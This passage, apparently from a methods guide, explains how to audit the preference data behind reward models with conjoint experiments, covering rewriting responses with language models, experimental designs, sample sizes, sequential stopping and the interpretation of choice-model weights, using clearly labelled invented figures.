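Going from 70% to 90% added almost nothing, while going from 90% to 100% added 0.30. The confidence intervals are wide, so this pattern may be noise, but the women may also have read "100%" as a promise that they could rely on the chatbot.

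The weights also depend on the range of levels that the researcher picks. Wang and colleagues report that cost accounted for only 2.5% of the total importance of the attributes, but that figure uses the weight of a single yuan (−0.095), and the monthly price ranged from 0 to 20 yuan. Over the whole range, cost is worth 1.9, more than any other attribute. Its share rises to 34%, and the share of accuracy falls from 24% to 17%. Similarly, an audit that compares 100 words with 400 will find length twice as important as one that compares 100 with 200. The levels should therefore cover the range that raters see in the real dataset.

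For an audit, though, the main limitation of a table is that it states the accuracy outright. The 0.940 measures how much the women valued a chatbot they knew to be accurate. Raters who label a preference dataset have to detect errors themselves, and some will miss them. Their choices therefore reflect both how much they care about correctness and how well they can recognize it, and a reward model learns from the combination. A table also changes how people judge tone, since someone may enjoy flattery in a response but reject an option labeled "agrees with the user".

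An audit of a preference dataset should therefore show raters the responses themselves. Tables are still useful for properties that no single response can display, such as a price or an accuracy rate over many answers. They can also help explain a low weight on correctness. If raters pick the correct response only when told which one is wrong, the developer should give them more time or better tools for checking facts. Those tools won't help if raters pick the wrong response even when they know about the error.

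### Rewriting with a language model

Writing hundreds of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. They can give the model a profile and have it write a response from scratch. Brauner compares this to a research assistant turning a specification into readable prose. But two responses written separately will differ in many small ways that nobody specified. Researchers can instead have the model rewrite an existing response and change one attribute.

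Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make training data for reward models by rewriting answers. A language model improves or worsens one attribute of an answer, such as factuality, and changes the rest as little as it can. The researchers acknowledge that these rewrites are approximate and may also change other features, such as length.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) examined such side changes by telling GPT-4o to make a response longer or shorter, or more positive or negative, and to change nothing else. The model nearly always corrected typos as well. When the response was itself a question, the model often answered it. Some text had no sentiment to reverse, which led to odd rewrites. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes "so that they're always the same size" to include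 the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

Unintended changes to the facts are the most worrying for an audit. GPT-4o made one response negative by changing what a criminal justice degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do, and another by turning a list of popular vegetables into a list of unpopular ones. A researcher who used these pairs to measure the effect of tone would also measure the effect of an error.

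### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to rewrite the response twice and discard the original. If the original is warm, the model rewrites it to be neutral, then rewrites the neutral version to be warm again. The researcher compares the two rewrites.

Suppose, for example, that the model polishes everything it rewrites, and that raters value the polish at 0.30 (an invented number). The true weight on warmth is 0.35. Comparing a warm original with its neutral rewrite gives 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, because only the neutral version has the polish. Comparing a neutral original with its warm rewrite gives 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. If both responses are rewrites, both have the polish, so the comparison gives the true weight, 0.35.

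The side changes don't need to be identical in every pair. Write the utility of a response as the value of the attribute plus the value of the side features, S. The difference between the second rewrite and the first is then

[V(warm) + S₂] − [V(neutral) + S₁]

If S₁ and S₂ are random draws from the same distribution, their difference averages zero, and only the effect of warmth remains.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a movie review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. Comparing the original reviews with each other made starting with a vowel seem to lower the score, and so did comparing originals with single rewrites. Both errors grew as the typos became more common, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to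 zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The correction depends on two assumptions. First, the side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The criminal justice example violates this, because the false claim appeared only in the negative version. The reward model scored the original at 0.107, the negative rewrite at 0.039 and the second, positive rewrite at 0.109. The double rewrite method would attribute the whole difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the false claim probably caused much of it. Rewrites that change length are also likely to violate the assumption, since a model may add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one.

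Second, the side features must add the same utility at every level of the attribute. If raters forgive typos in a warm response but not in a neutral one, the effects of the typos no longer cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward model scores. Human raters only choose between responses and don't score them, so random differences in other attributes add noise to their decisions, which shrinks the estimated weights. The double rewrite therefore corrects less completely with human raters than with reward models, but it is still usable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used it to write response pairs for 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, and had both people and reward models judge the pairs.

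### Adjusting for edits that remain imperfect

Suppose only some of the warm rewrites came out longer than their neutral versions. The researcher can measure length and include it in the regression. But other unintended changes may be harder to name, such as a slight shift in how expert the response sounds. Two recent methods try to adjust for these using a language model's numerical representation of the text.

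Controlling for all of those numbers doesn't work because they also represent whether the text is warm. No warm response would have the same numbers as a neutral one, so the researcher would have nothing to compare. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have an open model such as Llama 3 write the texts or repeat existing ones word for word. They record the model's internal representation of each text and train a neural network to compress it into a smaller summary that helps predict readers' reactions beyond what the feature of interest predicts. They then estimate the feature's effect while adjusting for this summary.

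They applied this to an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated biographies of candidates for Congress on a scale from 0 to 100. Mentioning a military background raised the rating by 4.9 points (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods that also adjust for the text gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points, the second of which is hardly believable on a 100-point scale.

The method requires randomly assigning texts to readers and setting the model to produce the same text every time from the same prompt. It also assumes that every reader perceives the feature the same way. If readers differ, as they might about what counts as warm, an extension of the method uses the actual feature to isolate the effect of the perceived feature.

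The most demanding assumption is separability: the feature can change while everything else that matters to readers stays the same. This assumption fails for agreement when a user holds a false belief, because a response can't agree with the belief and be fully correct. When Imai and Nakamura violated the assumption in simulations, every method they tried performed badly, including their own. If the summary predicts almost perfectly which texts have the feature, the assumption may not hold.

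Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change a text by strengthening one internal feature of a language model while it writes. Because this also alters other things about the text, they adjust for an embedding of the finished text. To preserve overlap, they first predict each number in the embedding from whether the text has the feature, and keep only the residual.

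Bounding the error in the estimated effect requires three assumptions. After the adjustment, texts with and without the feature must still overlap, their remaining differences in other attributes must be no larger than δ, and readers' reactions must change by no more than L per unit of those differences. The error is then at most 2Lδ. For example, if the remaining difference is at most 10 words and each word changes the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the error is at most 2 percentage points. In practice, the researcher has to guess both δ and L.

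The method for cleaning the embedding also has a weakness. If every warm response is 15 words longer than its neutral version, warmth predicts the extra length perfectly, so the cleaning removes the extra length from the controls and leaves it in the estimated effect of warmth. The validation could not detect this because it used reactions simulated from the cleaned embeddings, not reactions from human readers.

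Both methods can therefore help with side changes that occur in some pairs, but not with those that occur in every pair. They also analyze reactions to one text at a time, so an auditor would have to adapt them to choices between two responses. For most audits, it is easier to find the side changes and rewrite the responses before raters see them.

### Checks before raters see the responses

The first check is whether readers perceive the intended levels. Coders who don't know what the researcher intended should read the responses one at a time and code all five attributes. No coder should see two versions of the same response, since the contrast would reveal what had changed. If 10% of the warm responses don't read as warm, the invented weight on tone falls from 0.35 to about 0.31. Low agreement between coders is a reason to rewrite the instruction to the model as well as the responses.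 Reber and colleagues needed several rounds of reading the results and adjusting the prompt to arrive at good instructions.

Next, a subject expert should confirm that the version with an error contains exactly one false claim, that the other version contains none, and that the error isn't a matter of opinion. The expert should check every length of every response, because a language model has more opportunities to make mistakes in 400 words than in 100, and unplanned errors in the long versions would make raters appear to like length less than they do. Where a response admits uncertainty, the expert should also confirm that the question really is open.

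Finally, the researcher checks that no other attribute changed. A program can count words, bullets, headings and bold phrases, and the blind codes cover tone, honesty and correctness. For each attribute changed on purpose, every other attribute should have the same average at both levels. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable than to rely on a significance test, which can miss a large difference when the sample is small. In the invented audit, keeping the error in the honesty weight below 0.02 requires the average lengths at the two honesty levels to be within about 3.5% of each other, or three words in a 100-word response.

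Counts and codes cover only the attributes that somebody thought of. To look for others, the researcher can rewrite each response to change the intended attribute, rewrite it again to change that attribute back, and score the original and the second rewrite with a reward model. If the rewriting changed only the intended attribute, the two sets of scores should be similar. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment in HH-RLHF, the scores shifted, so the rewriting had changed something else. The test can miss a change that the second rewrite reverses, such as "able" becoming "unable" and then "able" again, so the researcher should also read a sample of the pairs side by side.

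## Choosing which responses to compare and how many comparisons to collect

Once a researcher can write a response for any profile, they must decide which responses to write and which pairs to show. Any two of the invented audit's 48 profiles can form a pair, so each prompt allows 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 comparisons, far more than an audit needs.

### Full, fractional and random designs

A full factorial design uses all 48 profiles. It lets the researcher estimate every attribute weight and every interaction, where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. But somebody has to write and check 48 responses for each prompt.

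A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the profiles in the full design. In a balanced subset, each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute. Balancing a pair of two-level attributes requires a multiple of four profiles, and balancing length, which has three levels, with a two-level attribute requires a multiple of six. The smallest balanced subset therefore has 12 profiles, a quarter of the full design.

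Fractional designs use fewer profiles but give up information about interactions. For example, a smaller version of the audit could have three attributes and use only four of the eight possible profiles. The last column adds 0.30 when a response is both warm and correct, on the assumption that raters value warmth more in correct responses.

| Correctness | Tone | Formatting | Utility (invented) | Utility with the interaction (invented) |
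|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error | Neutral | Bulleted | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One error | Warm | Plain | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| No error | Neutral | Plain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No error | Warm | Bulleted | 1.40 | 1.70 |

Without the interaction, the bulleted responses average 0.825 and the plain ones 0.575, a difference of 0.25, which is the true formatting weight. With the interaction, the difference rises by 60% to 0.40, even though raters like bullets no more than before. In these four profiles, bullets appear only when correctness and tone are both at their lower level or both at their higher level, so the effect of bullets is aliased, or confounded, with the interaction.

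Larger fractions can keep chosen interactions separate, but the researcher has to decide in advance which ones matter. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) compares designs made for a model without interactions, designs made for a model with them, and compromise designs that allow for either. The compromise designs held up best when the assumed model was wrong. They suit an auditor who suspects, but isn't sure, that bullets help long answers more than short ones.

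The third option is to draw the levels of each response at random. Over many pairs, each attribute is then uncorrelated with the other attributes and with any interaction. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* shows that an ordinary regression on the attribute levels recovers each AMCE even if the effect of one attribute depends on another. This regression may fail if the researcher rules out some combinations, such as bulleted responses of 100 words, because the attributes are then no longer independent. Random assignment also gives both responses the same level of correctness half the time, and those pairs provide no direct evidence about the weight of correctness.

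### How much each comparison adds

Let z be the list of attribute differences in a pair and p the probability that the first response wins. The information matrix of a logit model adds up one term for each comparison:

I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here z zᵀ is a table of the products of each pair of differences. The inverse of I gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimated weights. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when raters are evenly split and approaches zero as their choice becomes predictable.

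If two responses differ only in correctness, z is 1 and p is 69%, so each comparison adds 0.214. After n comparisons, the standard error of the weight is 1/√(0.214n). Estimating the weight of 0.80 to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 468 independent comparisons, and halving the standard error to 0.05 takes about 1,870.

A standard error of 0.1 is too large to detect the smaller weights reliably. The weight on admitting uncertainty, for example, is −0.20, only two standard errors from zero. Detecting it with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 790 comparisons between responses that differ only in that attribute.

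Correlations between attributes, which an experiment can avoid, increase the number of comparisons needed. If the differences in two attributes have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). That factor is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8, so the 468 comparisons become about 1,300, and it is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95.

To compare whole designs, researchers need a single measure of precision. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) defines the most common one, the D-error, as the determinant of the covariance matrix of the K estimated weights, raised to the power 1/K. A lower D-error means a more efficient design, but a design with a low D-error can still estimate individual weights imprecisely. With two attributes, a correlation of 0.8 between them raises the D-error by a factor of only 1.7, because the data still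 give a precise estimate of one combination of the two weights. An auditor who wants to separate the effects of correctness and length should therefore also check the standard errors of those two weights.

The formula also shows why it helps to vary several attributes at once. The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed to estimate all five invented weights with a standard error of 0.1 or less. When two responses differ in length, one is twice as long as the other, except under random assignment.

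| Design | Comparisons needed (invented audit) |
|---|---|
| One attribute differs in each pair, with a separate set of pairs for each | About 2,100 |
| Random levels | About 1,000 |
| Three of the five attributes differ in each pair, in balanced combinations | About 800 |
| All five differ in each pair, in balanced combinations | About 515 |

### Guessing the weights in advance

The information matrix contains p, which depends on the weights the study is meant to estimate, so comparing designs requires prior guesses of those weights. Researchers traditionally designed studies as if all the weights were zero, which makes every p one half. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable nonzero guesses produce more efficient designs. They swapped and relabeled attribute levels to bring the options in each choice closer in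 expected utility, a property called utility balance. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%.

The invented audit has less to gain from evenly matched pairs. Its most lopsided pair compares a correct, warm, bulleted, 400-word response that states no doubts with a response that is the opposite on every attribute. The first response wins 92% of the time, but the comparison still carries about 30% as much weight in the matrix as an evenly matched one. When all five attributes differ, the average p(1 − p) is 0.203, so perfect balance could raise it by at most a quarter. Lopsided pairs are much more wasteful when people choose more consistently.

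Perfect utility balance would also make the weights impossible to estimate. In the invented audit, a correct response of 100 words and a wrong one of 400 words have equal utility, so each wins half the time. If every pair were like this, raters with these weights would produce the same data as raters flipping coins. Huber and Zwerina treat utility balance as one aim alongside uncorrelated attributes, equal use of every level, and little overlap between the options' levels.

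Wrong guesses about the weights make the estimates less precise but don't bias them, as long as the researcher fixes the design before collecting choices. Suppose a researcher plans 468 comparisons assuming a correctness weight of 0.80, but the true weight is 2.0. Raters' choices are then more predictable than expected, so the standard error is 0.14 instead of 0.1. Huber and Zwerina found that their savings were smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong.

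Better guesses about the weights usually come from preliminary data. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025), a transport study that draws on Rose and Bliemer's 2009 work on efficient designs, used early estimates to refine its design before the main survey, though the refined design still had 60 choices. A researcher who is unsure of the guesses can instead use a Bayesian efficient design, which minimizes the average D-error over a range of plausible weights.

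Updating the design for each rater during the survey is riskier. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proves, for a simple case with two binary features, that using a person's earlier answers to choose questions whose options seem about equally attractive to them biases the estimated weights upward, and the smaller weight proportionally more. The bias arises because errors in the earlier answers help determine the later questions. In an audit, this could make a slight preference for bullet points look important.

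These trade-offs have no standard solution. *Constructing experimental designs for discrete-choice experiments* (2013), a task force report on health research, says that poor understanding of the techniques and software has made it harder to agree on standards. Utility balance brought only small gains in the invented audit, so a simple balanced design with rough guesses is a sensible default.

### Pairs that raters can judge

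The pairs that are most efficient in theory are often the hardest to judge. When all five attributes differ and the responses are close in utility, a rater has to weigh a factual error against extra length, a friendlier tone, bullets and an admission of doubt. If this makes raters' choices noisier, all the estimated weights shrink. In the invented audit, pairs that differ on all five attributes lose their advantage over pairs that differ on three once the extra noise shrinks the weights by about a quarter.

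Partial profile designs reduce the difficulty by holding some attributes constant within each pair. This overlap also helps when one attribute dominates. If a rater always picks the correct response, pairs that differ in correctness reveal nothing about the rater's preferences on tone. Pairs in which both responses are correct, or both are wrong, show what else the rater likes.

So far the calculations have assumed independent comparisons, but choices by the same rater tend to resemble each other. Some raters check facts carefully and others hardly at all. If each rater makes m comparisons and any two of the rater's choices have a correlation of ρ, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose that ρ is 0.05. The 468 comparisons that differ only in correctness become:

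| Comparisons per rater | Growth factor | Raters needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 468 | 468 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 113 | 565 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 46 | 920 |

With this correlation, one rater can't provide more information than 20 independent comparisons, however many tasks they complete. If recruiting is expensive, assigning 20 tasks per rater may still be cheaper, as long as fatigue doesn't make the later answers worse. A few of those tasks can also be repeats, to measure how often raters contradict themselves.

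The analysis should group the data in the same way, with standard errors clustered by rater to allow for any dependence among one person's choices. Prompts create a similar problem, because an error about Stonehenge may bother raters less than an error about a drug dose. A thousand comparisons on five prompts are weak evidence of how raters treat errors in general, so it is better to spread the comparisons over many prompts and check how much the estimates vary between them.

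### Optimal designs for training reward models

Computer scientists have applied similar mathematics to the related problem of choosing which of many thousands of unlabeled pairs a developer should pay raters to label. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) represent each question and answer as a list of numbers derived from embeddings, then calculate how often to sample each question to minimize the largest error in the predicted rewards.

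They tested this on 2,000 questions from an Anthropic preference dataset with two answers per question. Their method needed 300 labels to rank the answers as accurately as the closest alternatives did with 1,000. On Nectar, a dataset with several answers per question, it needed 150 labels and the closest alternative needed 500. But they simulated the raters' feedback with the same kind of choice model they used to estimate preferences. The results therefore show how much a good design reduces the number of labels needed when raters follow that model, which real raters may not do.

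Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also choose all the pairs before anyone labels them. They aim to limit the gap in quality between the best available response and the one the learned reward picks, on the prompt where that gap is largest.

Both methods leave p(1 − p) out of the information matrix because it depends on the unknown weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include it by updating the weight estimates as labels arrive. In a simulation with five weights and 1,000 labels, leaving the factor out made the D-error about 1.6 times as large, while choosing pairs at random made the D-error 5.4 times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for comparisons of two answers. The factor matters less when no pair has one strongly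 preferred answer, which may explain the different results.

Liu and colleagues also choose which rater should judge each pair. The most consistent rater isn't always the most informative. Suppose two responses differ in utility by 2 for an ordinary rater, and a more consistent rater's weights are all three times as large. The ordinary rater's choice adds 0.105 to the information about the shared weights, while the consistent rater's choice adds only 0.022 because it is so predictable. For an evenly matched pair, though, the consistent rater's choice adds nine times as much as the ordinary rater's.

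They then tested the methods on real ratings from PRISM, with a budget of 5,000 labels. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of two to four responses to each question, and measured how highly people had rated the picks. The picks averaged 69.7 when their method chose both the pairs and the raters, and 68.7 when both were chosen at random. When the method chose only the pairs, the average was 68.4, so choosing the pairs brought no benefit by itself. The large savings in simulations have not carried over fully to real raters.

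These methods are designed for good predictions or rankings, whereas an audit needs interpretable weights. This difference is less of a mathematical obstacle than it seems, because Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, when the matrix leaves out p(1 − p), the design with the smallest worst-case prediction error also has the smallest D-error. Their designs are unsuitable for an audit because of the features: a design can cover a hundred embedding dimensions well and still leave correctness correlated with length, particularly if the embeddings barely represent correctness. An auditor can instead run the same algorithm on the five attribute differences and the 1,128 possible pairs.

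However, auditors should not copy the selection of the most informative raters, because that would change whose preferences the audit measures. An audit is supposed to describe the people who label the developer's data. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) offers a more useful extension, selecting comparisons in batches so that many people can work at the same time.

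### Language models as sources of guesses and as stand-ins

If no pilot data exist, a language model can supply the prior guesses. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested this in *Agentic-Priors* on seven datasets of choices, such as travel, cars and credit cards. Utility weights have no natural unit, so they asked the model for trade-offs that are easier to picture, such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour, and converted the answers into weights. An audit has no price, but it could use length instead, by asking the model how many extra words would make up for one error.

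The language model's guesses were as useful as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people, measured by log-loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes. With 25 people or more, the survey's own average weights were at least as good on every dataset. The model's ranges were also much too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before they worked well. A language model can therefore help design a pilot study, but its guesses add little after a pilot with 25 raters.

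A more ambitious idea is to replace the raters with language models. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies with five models, giving each simulated person the demographic details of a real participant and the same options. The models usually got the direction of an effect right, but their estimates of its size were often off by more than 5 percentage points on average, which is as large as a typical effect in such studies. None of the models reliably reproduced individual choices, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would.

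Those results may even overstate the models' ability, since the published findings could have been in their training data. But the researchers deliberately used cheap models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may do better, but an auditor would need real raters to find out.

A simulated choice may also depend on details that no person would notice. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024, since updated with newer models) asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Adding four invisible characters to the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's from 92% to 59%. Repeating the same question can't expose this problem because the text doesn't change.

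Reasonable changes in wording also mattered. Mohammadi wrote 1,024 versions of the flight question and added the word "only" before the lower price in each. This made one model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and it made no difference in the rest. A researcher who tested a single version could have reported either effect.

This is a serious weakness for an audit of tone and formatting, because the study works by making small changes to text. Simulated raters are still useful for testing the survey software and the analysis code, but their choices shouldn't count toward the 468 comparisons because they reflect a language model's preferences rather than people's.

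### Stopping when there is enough data

With ordinary statistics, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they look convincing produces false findings. Auditors may be tempted to do this because the right sample size depends on weights that nobody knows yet. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* simulates a study in which no attribute has any effect. The researcher checks one effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and declares success whenever the p-value is 0.05 or lower. In about 35% of the simulations, the researcher declares a false success at some point, instead of the intended 5%.

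The paper replaces the p-value with a measure of evidence, E, that allows for repeated checks. If an attribute has no effect, the expected value of E is at most 1 whenever the researcher chooses to stop, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of raters. When that number, G, is large,

E ≈ √(λ / (λ + G)) · exp(t²G / (2(λ + G)))

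Here t is the estimated effect divided by its rater-clustered standard error. The researcher must fix the constant λ before looking at any data, and usually chooses it to give the narrowest interval at the planned sample size.

This protection makes each individual check stricter. An estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero would pass the ordinary test, but at the planned sample size it gives an E of 1.8. For E to reach 20, the estimate must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero, so the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as usual. In data from a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, the ordinary method found that 24 of 27 effects differed clearly from zero, and the new method found 20.

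In return, studies with large effects can end early. In the asylum data, the effect of the reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. In simulations of effects twice as large as the researcher had planned for, stopping early saved close to 65% of the sample on average.

The savings are much less certain if the plan was accurate. With a sample that gives an ordinary test an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the final estimate has only about a 41% chance of being more than 3.0 standard errors from zero. Earlier checks raise the chance of detection somewhat, but a researcher who wants to stop early should plan for a larger maximum sample.

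An auditor also has to decide when to stop collecting comparisons. Stopping when the intervals for all five attributes are narrow enough to act on, whether or not they include zero, is better than stopping as soon as an effect becomes significant. Stopping at significance tends to exaggerate the size of the effect, and an attribute with no effect would usually keep the study running to its maximum. An auditor who tests all five attributes for significance should also raise the threshold for E from 20 to 100, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at about 5%.

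The method applies to AMCEs and other quantities from ordinary linear regression, but not directly to logit weights or the ratios between them. The auditor can use the AMCEs to decide when to stop collecting comparisons, then fit the choice model to the finished dataset.

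## Fitting the choice model and interpreting its coefficients

The experiment produces a table that lists, for each choice, the rater, the prompt, the two profiles and the response the rater picked. A computer can estimate attribute weights from this table in a few seconds. Interpreting the weights is harder, because their size depends on the levels tested, how noisy the choices were and which responses the experiment included.

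### Coding the levels and fitting the weights

The auditor first converts each response's levels into numbers. Dummy coding gives every level except one its own column, which contains 1 if the response has that level and 0 otherwise. The level without a column is the reference level, and the weights measure changes from it. In the invented audit, the comparison between the short correct answer (A) and the long, bulleted wrong one (B) looks like this:

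| | No error | 200 words | 400 words | Warm | Bulleted | Admits uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A − B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Length now has two weights, 0.40 for 200 words and 0.80 for 400, both compared with 100 words. Coding length as a number of doublings would use only one weight, but it assumes that every doubling has the same effect. A sensible approach is to fit the two weights first and switch to doublings only if the weight for 400 words is about twice the weight for 200.

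The choice of reference level doesn't affect the model's predictions. Going from 200 words to 400 is worth 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, although neither is the reference. Some software instead uses effects coding, which codes a two-level attribute as −1 and +1. The levels are then two units apart, so the coefficient for correctness is 0.40 instead of 0.80. Anyone comparing published weights should check which coding the researchers used.

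Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in correctness and raters choose the correct response in 69 of them. The log-likelihood of these choices is 69 · ln(p) + 31 · ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.69, and the weight that gives this win rate is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. With several attributes, there is no such simple formula, so the software adjusts all the weights together until no change improves the fit. The fitted model's predictions then match the observed total for each attribute. If raters chose 600 bulleted responses, for example, the predicted probabilities for all the bulleted responses also add up to 600.

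Economists call this model the conditional logit. The probability of choosing response j is exp(Vⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the responses in the task. With two responses per task, this reduces to the logistic regression on differences that auditors fit to existing labels.

The procedure fails if an attribute predicts the choices perfectly. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between hotel rooms for a user. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini-3.1-Pro always took the cheaper room. A larger weight on price would always have fitted those choices slightly better, so the weight had no finite estimate. If raters chose the correct response in every pair that differed in correctness, the auditor should report that instead of a weight.

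The constant for position on the screen can be large. When Gemini had no information about the user, its constant for the second room was −2.42, which implies that it would choose the first of two identical rooms 92% of the time.

### Standard errors for repeated raters and prompts

Clustered standard errors allow for the resemblance between choices by the same rater or on the same prompt. For each comparison, the auditor multiplies the model's error, y − p, by the attribute differences z, where y is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. Adding these products up within each rater gives a total s for that rater. The variance of the weights is then

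I⁻¹ (Σ s sᵀ) I⁻¹

where I is the information matrix and the sum runs over raters. If a rater's errors all point the same way, they accumulate in s instead of canceling, and the variance grows. The weights themselves don't change.

To allow for both raters and prompts, the auditor calculates the variance three times, clustering by rater, by prompt, and by each combination of rater and prompt. The two-way variance is the sum of the first two minus the third. Suppose the three standard errors for the correctness weight are 0.07, 0.09 and 0.05 (invented numbers). The two-way standard error is √(0.07² + 0.09² − 0.05²), or about 0.10, twice the figure that ignores repeated raters and prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the weight widens from 0.70–0.90 to 0.60–1.00. With only a handful of prompts, even this interval is usually too narrow, because a few prompt totals give a poor estimate of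 how much prompts vary in general.

### Exchange rates

The exchange rate between two attributes is the ratio of their weights. In the invented audit, it takes 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 doublings of length to offset an error. The auditor can convert all the attributes into length this way:

| Change in the response | Doublings of length | Equivalent change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a factual error | 2.0 | 4 times as long |
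| Warm and agreeing tone | 0.875 | 83% longer |
| Bulleted formatting | 0.625 | 54% longer |
| Admitting uncertainty | −0.5 | 29% shorter |

These figures are easier to discuss with a developer than weights are. For example, a response that admits uncertainty must be about 141 words long to be preferred as often as a 100-word response that doesn't. But the figures apply only within the range tested. The audit tested nothing longer than 400 words, so it provides no evidence that an 800-word wrong answer would be preferred as often as a correct 200-word one.

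Ratios are also less precise than the weights they come from. If r is the ratio a/b, its variance is approximately

[Var(a) + r² Var(b) − 2r Cov(a, b)] / b²

If each weight has a standard error of 0.1 and their covariance is zero, the delta method gives the exchange rate a standard error of 0.56 and a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.1 doublings. This approximation is unreliable when the denominator is uncertain. Fieller's method handles that case better and gives 1.2 to 4.0 doublings, or a response between 2.3 and 16 times as long. An experiment large enough to show that raters value both attributes may therefore still be too small to estimate the exchange rate precisely. The denominator should be an attribute whose weight is large and well measured.

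*Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) points out that if raters differ, the ratio of their average weights isn't the average of their individual ratios. Suppose all raters have a correctness weight of 0.80, but half have a length weight of 0.20 and half 0.60. Their individual exchange rates between length and correctness are 4 and 1.3, which average 2.7, while the ratio of the average weights is 0.80/0.40, or 2.

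### Relative importance depends on the levels

Many conjoint studies also report each attribute's "relative importance", which is the gap between its most and least attractive levels divided by the sum of these gaps over all attributes. In the invented audit, the gaps are 0.80 for correctness, 0.80 for length, 0.35 for tone, 0.25 for formatting and 0.20 for honesty, which add up to 2.40. Length therefore accounts for 33% of the total, the same as correctness.

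If the researcher had left out the 400-word level, the gap for length would be 0.40 and the total 2.00. Length's share would fall to 20% and correctness's would rise to 40%, even though the raters and their preferences would be the same.

Acharya and colleagues use another definition, the share of the variance in utility that comes from each attribute. This gives different answers again:

| Levels of length | Length, share of range | Correctness, share of range | Length, share of variance | Correctness, share of variance |
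|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 20% | 40% | 16% | 62% |
| 100, 200 and 400 words | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Both definitions are reasonable, but their results depend on the experiment as well as the raters. A statement such as "length matters as much as correctness" should therefore specify the levels used. The exchange rate of two doublings per error is the same in both rows, so it is the better figure to report.

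### Comparing weights from two datasets

Developers can't tell whether one group of raters cares more about correctness than another just by comparing the groups' estimated correctness weights. Each estimate is the underlying weight multiplied by a scale factor, and only their product can be estimated from the choices. The scale factor is smaller when choices are noisier, which shrinks all of a group's estimates.

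Suppose the developer audits two more groups:

| Raters (invented) | Correctness | One doubling of length | Doublings that offset an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Second group | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Third group | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The second and third groups have the same correctness weight. The second group's weights are all half the original group's, as they would be if it had the same priorities but twice as much noise. The third group has different priorities, because it accepts less extra length to avoid an error. The scale factor cancels out of the ratio of two weights, so these exchange rates can be compared across datasets.

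The hotel study contains a striking real example. Reusens and colleagues fitted the same model to three language models' choices and calculated how much each would pay for access to the hotel club:

| Language model | Weight on club access | Weight on price | Implied payment for club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
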